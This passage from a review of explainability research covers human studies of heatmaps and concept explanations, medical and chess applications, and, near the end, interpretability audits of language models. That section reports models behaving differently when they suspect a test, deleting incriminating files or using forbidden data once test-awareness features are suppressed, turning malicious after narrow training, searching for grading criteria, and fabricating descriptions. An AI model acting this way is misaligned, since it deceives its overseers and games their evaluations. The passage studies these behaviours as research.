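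Fel, Picard and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. Volunteers saw five image crops from one class, four of which shared a concept, and picked the odd one out. Machine learning experts were right 70% of the time and non-experts 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. With crops from CRAFT's narrower sub-concepts, accuracy rose to 75% and 67%, though the gain was statistically significant only for non-experts. People need to recognise a concept before they can use it, but they can do this task without knowing anything about the model.

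### Telling correct predictions from wrong ones

Someone who uses a model's advice usually wants to know whether the advice is right. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of this question with 50 people each. They compared Grad-CAM with BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, three models that are explainable by design. BagNet scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the scores. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree use prototypes, which ProtoTree arranges in a decision tree.

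In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct one. The class names were hidden, so people had to rely on the explanations. The results for bird species were:

| | Accepted a correct prediction | Accepted a wrong prediction | Picked the correct class of four |
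|---|---|---|---|
| **Grad-CAM** | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| **BagNet** | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| **ProtoPNet** | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| **ProtoTree** | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly. When the model was wrong, the Grad-CAM heatmaps helped people work out what it had predicted but did not help them see that it was wrong. Participants identified the class the model had chosen 53.6% of the time, but picked the correct class 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

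Grad-CAM did best when people compared four explanations and worst when they had to reject a single wrong prediction. If a team had run only one of these tasks, its choice of method would have depended on which task it ran.

Prototypes are harder to compare with heatmaps because each method explained a different model. Kim, Meister and colleagues also simplified the prototype explanations. For example, ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, but participants made only the last two decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE also hides the prototypes' activation values and sorts the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models work. That could have put ProtoPNet and ProtoTree at a disadvantage, but it doesn't affect the results for Grad-CAM.

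HIVE left out TCAV and other global post hoc methods because its tasks concern single predictions. A TCAV score for a species is the same for every photograph of that species, so it would do little to help people spot the ones the model misclassified.

### Decisions with a concept bottleneck model

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, measured people's decisions directly. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people told apart two species of sparrow. One group worked alone, and a second saw the model's answer. A third group also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird. A fourth could change these concepts and see whether the model's answer changed.

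| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 76% | 73% |
| **Answer only** | 81% | 79% |
| **Answer and concepts** | 83% | 82% |
| **Answer and editable concepts** | 83% | 83% |

The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on 80% of them. A person who always copied its answers would therefore have scored 80%, only slightly less than the groups with concepts. Both concept groups did significantly better than people working alone, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer.

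Concepts seemed to help some people resist the model's mistakes. On emails the model got wrong, participants who saw concepts they couldn't edit were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only the model's answer. There was no such significant difference for sparrows.

When people edited concepts, they mostly chose sensible ones. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. But about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, just significantly above that of the answer-only group (p = 0.049), though people who bother to edit may simply be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding people who never edited made no difference in the email study, but such people might matter more in a harder task.

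They conclude that concept bottleneck models help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to see and people edit them. This is plausible, but the two studies differed in data type, task familiarity and concept clarity at once, so they can't show which difference mattered.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested whether saliency maps help experts who already have concept explanations. Experts who could see and edit a model's concepts were 75% accurate, and those who also saw saliency maps were 81.7% accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Editing concepts didn't significantly improve accuracy either, and according to the study, it can lead to over-trust. As Bogani and colleagues point out, every expert had both AI assistance and concepts, so the results don't show how much the concepts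 themselves contributed.

### Liking an explanation

Many studies ask participants only for their opinion. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a saliency map gave them enough information and whether it made them trust the model's classification. A map that made people trust wrong classifications would score well on the second question.

*LLEXICORP* (2025) reports people's opinions of concept descriptions shown with saliency maps. Participants agreed with the highlighted areas only 61% of the time. When they accepted both the visual pattern and the highlighted area, they called the explanation useful in 89% of cases. This shows that people want a concept to appear where the map highlights it, but the participants only judged the explanations and did not have to use them for a task.

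*FaCT* (2025) collected judgements from 38 people on concepts shown with and without heatmaps. No participant saw both versions of the same concept, which avoids one source of bias, but the judgements are still about the concepts rather than the model's behaviour.

In studies that measured both people's opinions and their performance, the two often didn't match. In Achtibat and colleagues' test with a black border, for example, the most confident group was the least accurate. In HIVE, people rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good", then lowered the rating after seeing their results. They still said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones.

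Bogani and colleagues found a difference in the other direction. In the sparrow task, participants who edited concepts were more accurate than those who saw only the model's answer, but less inclined to agree that the model could outperform a novice. Their doubt may have been reasonable, because they had seen the model miss a striped chest. Overall trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a good explanation needn't raise trust, and lower trust isn't necessarily a bad result.

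Checking a measure against human annotations, as Oliva and Lago-Fernández did, cannot replace these experiments. A heatmap that correctly showed the husky model relying on snow would score poorly on that check, because people would mark the dog. In HIVE, how well a Grad-CAM heatmap located the object had almost no relation to participants' confidence in the prediction.

### Whether to compare methods or models

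All of these experiments compare ways of explaining a model. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, argue that the field has put almost all its effort into building and comparing methods, and should now measure how understandable the models themselves are. They consider existing methods mature enough to compare what different models represent and compute. They say researchers have largely neglected the harder task of finding out whether people can understand a model. By people, they mean the independent evaluators on whom certification depends, rather than experts who confirm what they already expect.

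The fox results give this some support. None of the heatmap or concept methods helped, so another method of the same kind might not help either, but a different model might. However, Colin and colleagues changed both the model and the images across their three scenarios, so we can't tell whether the model caused the failure.

A companion study by the same researchers, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), compares several vision transformers. They extracted features from each model with sparse autoencoders, showed people what each feature responds to, and asked them to predict where it would activate in a new image. Features from models trained on labelled images were consistently easier to predict than those from self-supervised and foundation models, which learn mostly without such labels. Models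 that group images by meaning much as people do also tended to have more predictable features.

Such a ranking still depends on the method used to explain the models. People predicted the same husky model's outputs with 71% accuracy after seeing ACE explanations and 94% after seeing CRAFT explanations, so an evaluator who used only ACE would have judged the model much harder to understand. Sparse autoencoders may likewise suit some vision transformers better than others, and their features can change between training runs. These differences are a strong reason to keep comparing methods, and a ranking would be more convincing if it stayed the same under several of them.

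Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, note that researchers often validate interpretation methods on only a handful of examples, and they argue for stricter grading. Their framework, TRUST, has five tiers. A method must first describe the model accurately and be relevant to the user's task. It then needs review by independent experts, stable results that different users understand in the same way, and tests on dozens of tasks. At the top tier, it must lead to new findings that later experiments confirm.

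Their expert reviews address people's tendency to approve whatever sounds plausible. In a study of an inherited heart disease, biologists reviewed pairs of genes that a method called iterative random forests had linked to the disease. The researchers mixed in random and lower-ranked pairs without telling the biologists which were which. If experts approve of the random pairs just as often, their approval is not evidence for the method. Colin and colleagues' maps made without the model served the same purpose. However, Sanchez and Yu developed their principles from work on iterative random forests, so that method's good grades are weak evidence that the framework works for other methods.

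*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability can help evaluate models, for example by finding faulty mechanisms behind their outputs, but only if its methods produce claims that others can reproduce and could disprove. By that standard, evaluators need evidence about a method before they use it to certify a model.

In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas also criticises the number of new methods. He helped organise a workshop on practical applications of explainable AI and was surprised by how few papers about applications it received. Most of the experiments with people did not test practical applications either. Their participants were usually online workers classifying birds or foxes, with little at stake and no experience of the model, and many spent less than 15 minutes on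 the task.

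## Evidence from use on working systems

Some doctors, chess professionals and AI developers have used explanations to learn things they could check against other evidence. In an early case, heatmaps showed that the horse classifier relied on a source tag. Later cases in medicine, chess and language models used concept methods, though some of the checks were much stricter than others.

### Grading eye disease

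Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that threatens sight, from 0 (no disease) to 4. Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment, and different signs matter at different grades. To test whether the model relied on the same signs, Kim and colleagues computed one TCAV score for each sign and grade, which gave a global explanation of the model.

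For grade 4, the scores were high for signs that doctors use and low for one that they don't. For grade 1, the model also responded to a type of aneurysm, labelled HMA, that is more common at grade 2. This seemed to fit the model's known tendency to grade mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight for grade 1.

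The TCAV result explains the fault less well than it appears to. A high TCAV score for grade 1 means that moving the activations towards HMA raises the grade 1 score. On its own, that would make the model more likely to choose grade 1 when it detects HMA, but the fault is that it chooses grade 2. A better test would have measured how HMA affects the grade 2 score in photographs of grade 1 eyes. Nor did anyone test whether changing the model as the doctor suggested would reduce its mistakes. The case shows that TCAV can help a specialist identify a specific disagreement with the model, but it doesn't establish what caused the errors.

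*Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) studied the same disease with newly trained models. It compared the examples of each sign with 20 different sets of images that lacked the sign, and tested whether the TCAV scores differed consistently. Using such images instead of random ones improved the CAVs in Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma network.

### Heatmaps and words in the clinic

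Heatmaps are widely used in medical imaging, and doctors' reactions to them are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues describe a study of retinal images in which saliency maps differed considerably from specialists' annotations. In another study, on collapsed lungs, physicians rated attention maps from a vision transformer higher than Grad-CAM heatmaps.

The reaction was worse in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which tested heatmaps for a model that diagnoses a group of muscle diseases. On one measure of overlap, agreement with seven radiologists ranged from 0.05 to 0.41 for the heatmaps and from 0.47 to 0.97 for reference masks. The radiologists complained that the highlights were too broad, missed relevant areas and favoured one side of the body. Five of the seven said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

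Their distrust may have been justified, but overlap scores and opinions can't show whether the heatmap or the model was at fault. A first step would be to cover the highlighted tissue and check whether the model's output changes.

Another approach, used in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026), is to pair heatmaps with text from a language model, on the grounds that heatmaps alone are often ambiguous or anatomically imprecise. The text is easier to read, but if the language model only describes the highlighted region, the doctor learns what is there but not which property the classifier used.

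In *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023) looked for the features that separate malignant from benign skin lesions in general, so their explanation is global. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's activations, then approximated its weights as a weighted sum of CLIP's vectors for 14 ordinary adjectives. "Low contrast" and "coarse" counted most towards melanoma, and "smooth" and "round" counted most against it.

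To test the words, 12 people without medical training classified 50 pictures of skin lesions, then did the task again with the top three words for each class in front of them. Average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 62.0%, and nine of the 12 improved. They got no feedback on their first answers, but some of the gain could still have come from practice because no group repeated the task without the words.

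This is decent evidence that the words capture something true about melanoma, but not that they describe the classifier. The cosine similarity between the classifier's weights and the approximation was only 0.10, so the words account for about 1% of the squared length of the weight vector. "Asymmetric" counted against melanoma, contrary to medical knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that shortcuts in the datasets may explain part of what the words miss. An explanation can evidently help people with a task even if it captures little of what the model does.

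### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 study, nonetheless found that many human chess concepts could be read from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and strong players lack. They also asked whether people could learn these concepts, which researchers can check by testing chess players.

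AlphaZero picks a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along the line it preferred with those along inferior lines. They looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t,

where zₜ⁺ are the activations on the preferred line and zₜ⁻ those on an inferior one. The direction then stands for something that the better plan has more of. Nobody has to label any positions.

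Schut and colleagues first tested whether the directions could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they needed a version that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. This requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then trained the weaker version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest, and it learned much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A final filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because activations from human games could account for them at least as well as activations from AlphaZero's games, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

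Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before solving new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles illustrated the same concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **2** | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| **3** | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
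| **4** | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to gain an advantage by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

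The explanation is global because the direction applies to many positions, and local because each worked solution explains one plan. The concept has no name, which is unusual for a concept explanation. Schut and colleagues tried to describe it in words but admit that they may not have captured it. The players learned it from examples, much as people learn what "striped" means.

The evidence is good for a study with four participants, but it has gaps. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The results include eight gains, two losses and three ties that add up to 11 puzzles, so the standard error should be at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain could still be real, but it is less certain than reported.

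The experiment also had no control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may have picked up its general style or started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players of this strength are less susceptible to it. A direction that is useful for teaching also may not be what made AlphaZero choose the plan. One could test this by removing the direction from the activations and checking whether AlphaZero still finds the plan.

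Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65% from deeper ones. An analyst who tested only textbook concepts would probably miss much of what the deeper layers do, which is a reason to look for unnamed concepts as well.

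### Auditing language models

Language models can describe their own reasoning, so a tool that examines activations has to reveal more than auditors can learn by reading the model's text. Some of the best evidence that such tools can do this comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved very well in tests designed to tempt it into misconduct, but it often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. To investigate whether it behaved well partly for that reason, Anthropic compared sparse autoencoder features in an early training snapshot and in the final model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on the test scenarios, features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text" were among those whose activation had grown most, a global finding because it concerns a set of scenarios.

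They then suppressed such features, and similar directions obtained from pairs of contrasting prompts, while the model worked through 100 scenarios. Without suppression, the model mentioned being tested in over 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the directions made it mention being tested less often, and suppressing some of them led it to misbehave, in at most 8 to 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features with equal strength led to no misbehavior.

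In one scenario, the unmodified model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, so its output alone gave no reason to suspect that test awareness played a part. When a "testing" direction was suppressed, the model deleted the files.

The labels are a weak point because the "fake or suspicious content" feature also responds to false statements and promotes words such as "fraud". Suppressing it might therefore make the model less alert to wrongdoing rather than to tests. One transcript is evidence against this explanation, because the model, with the feature suppressed, used data it had been told not to use while writing that this broke the rules. Anthropic also found that, without intervention, the features only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. Test awareness therefore seems to explain a small part of the model's good behaviour. Even with the directions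 suppressed, the model did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios.

OpenAI has used features to investigate emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice about one subject becomes malicious on unrelated ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) compared features before and after such training. It found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the behaviour more strongly than any other and could predict whether a model would show it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

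The features that change most in training aren't necessarily the ones that cause the problem. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore apply the logic of a saliency map to features instead of inputs. For a feature with direction d, activations a and average activations ā, the attribution is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d),

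where g is the gradient of the loss, a number that is lower when the model finds the response more probable. Suppose the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit of the feature, and the feature is 2 units above its average. Then δ = 0.5 × 2 = 1, so resetting the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 1 and make the response less likely. This is gradient times input, measured from a baseline, and it has the same weakness when the model's response to a feature levels off.

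Each attribution is local, since it concerns one response. But a feature, unlike a pixel, keeps its meaning across prompts, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the attributions over many prompts. They used 35 pairs of good and bad answers for a model trained to give inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs for a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

The same feature, which the researchers called "provocative", ranked first both times. It was associated with words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". Amplifying it in a model that had neither fault increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, more than amplifying any other feature they tried. Someone reading the answers would probably have treated malice and excessive agreement as separate problems. The experiment shows that one feature can produce both, but not how much of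 either it normally causes. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines features with the opposite effect.

Developers also use features to decide which transcripts to read. Anthropic experimented with using features in its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The April system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic screened samples of training transcripts for features related to deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concerns. If a feature was unusually active, another model sorted the transcript into a group, and people read the most worrying groups. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work.

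Anyone reading that transcript could have seen the search, so the feature was useful for finding the transcript among a great many others. The reader can then check directly whether something went wrong, but not whether "manipulation" is the right word for what the model was doing. The same system card reports that amplifying features linked to transgressive actions encouraged those actions in some contexts and discouraged them in others, perhaps by making the violation more salient. An active "manipulation" feature is therefore a reason to read a transcript, but not enough to conclude that the model was being manipulative.

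Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports findings from a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. In one test, Mythos 5 described an image in detail, although a placeholder had replaced it. The output and the placeholder are enough to show that the model's description was false, but the tool's descriptions repeatedly referred to fabrication, which suggests that the model was not just confused. In another case, the model had to search a knowledge base exhaustively but stopped after one query. The tool's output mentioned a token budget running out, although 2.43 million tokens remained.

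These are local explanations, and the important part of each is the hardest to verify. Anthropic cautions that the tool can hallucinate, and that its descriptions show what the model associates with a situation, not what it is reasoning about. To test the explanation of the early stop, one could suppress the model's representation of a shrinking budget and see whether it keeps searching. That test would meet the standard of the Sonnet 4.5 experiment.

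### What published cases leave out

A single well-checked case shows that an explanation method can produce a true and useful finding, but it provides very little evidence about how often the method does so. Suppose a team follows up 100 leads from a method and publishes the three most striking successes. The published account would look the same whether 90 of the leads were right or ten. A team whose leads were all wrong would probably publish nothing.

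Of these cases, the chess study comes closest to giving the missing numbers, because it reports how many concepts the filters removed and that the grandmasters got worse on two of 13. Anthropic describes its flagged transcripts as a few examples out of many more, but gives no false-alarm rate in the accounts above. Missed cases are even harder to count, because the screening won't flag misbehavior that doesn't activate any of the chosen features.

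Nearly all of these reports also come from people with a stake in the method or the model. TCAV's inventors carried out the first retinopathy study, and Been Kim, who led that work, is also an author of the chess study. The language model audits come from the companies that built the models. The published cases are therefore more likely to be the favourable ones, though this doesn't make the findings wrong, and outsiders often lack the access needed to repeat them.

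Controlled tests can supply error rates, though usually for artificial tasks. A hospital could come closer to an error rate for its own model by recording, before any testing, which signs the TCAV results suggest should change a grade and in which direction. It could then edit those signs in a fixed set of images and publish every result, including those where the grade didn't change.
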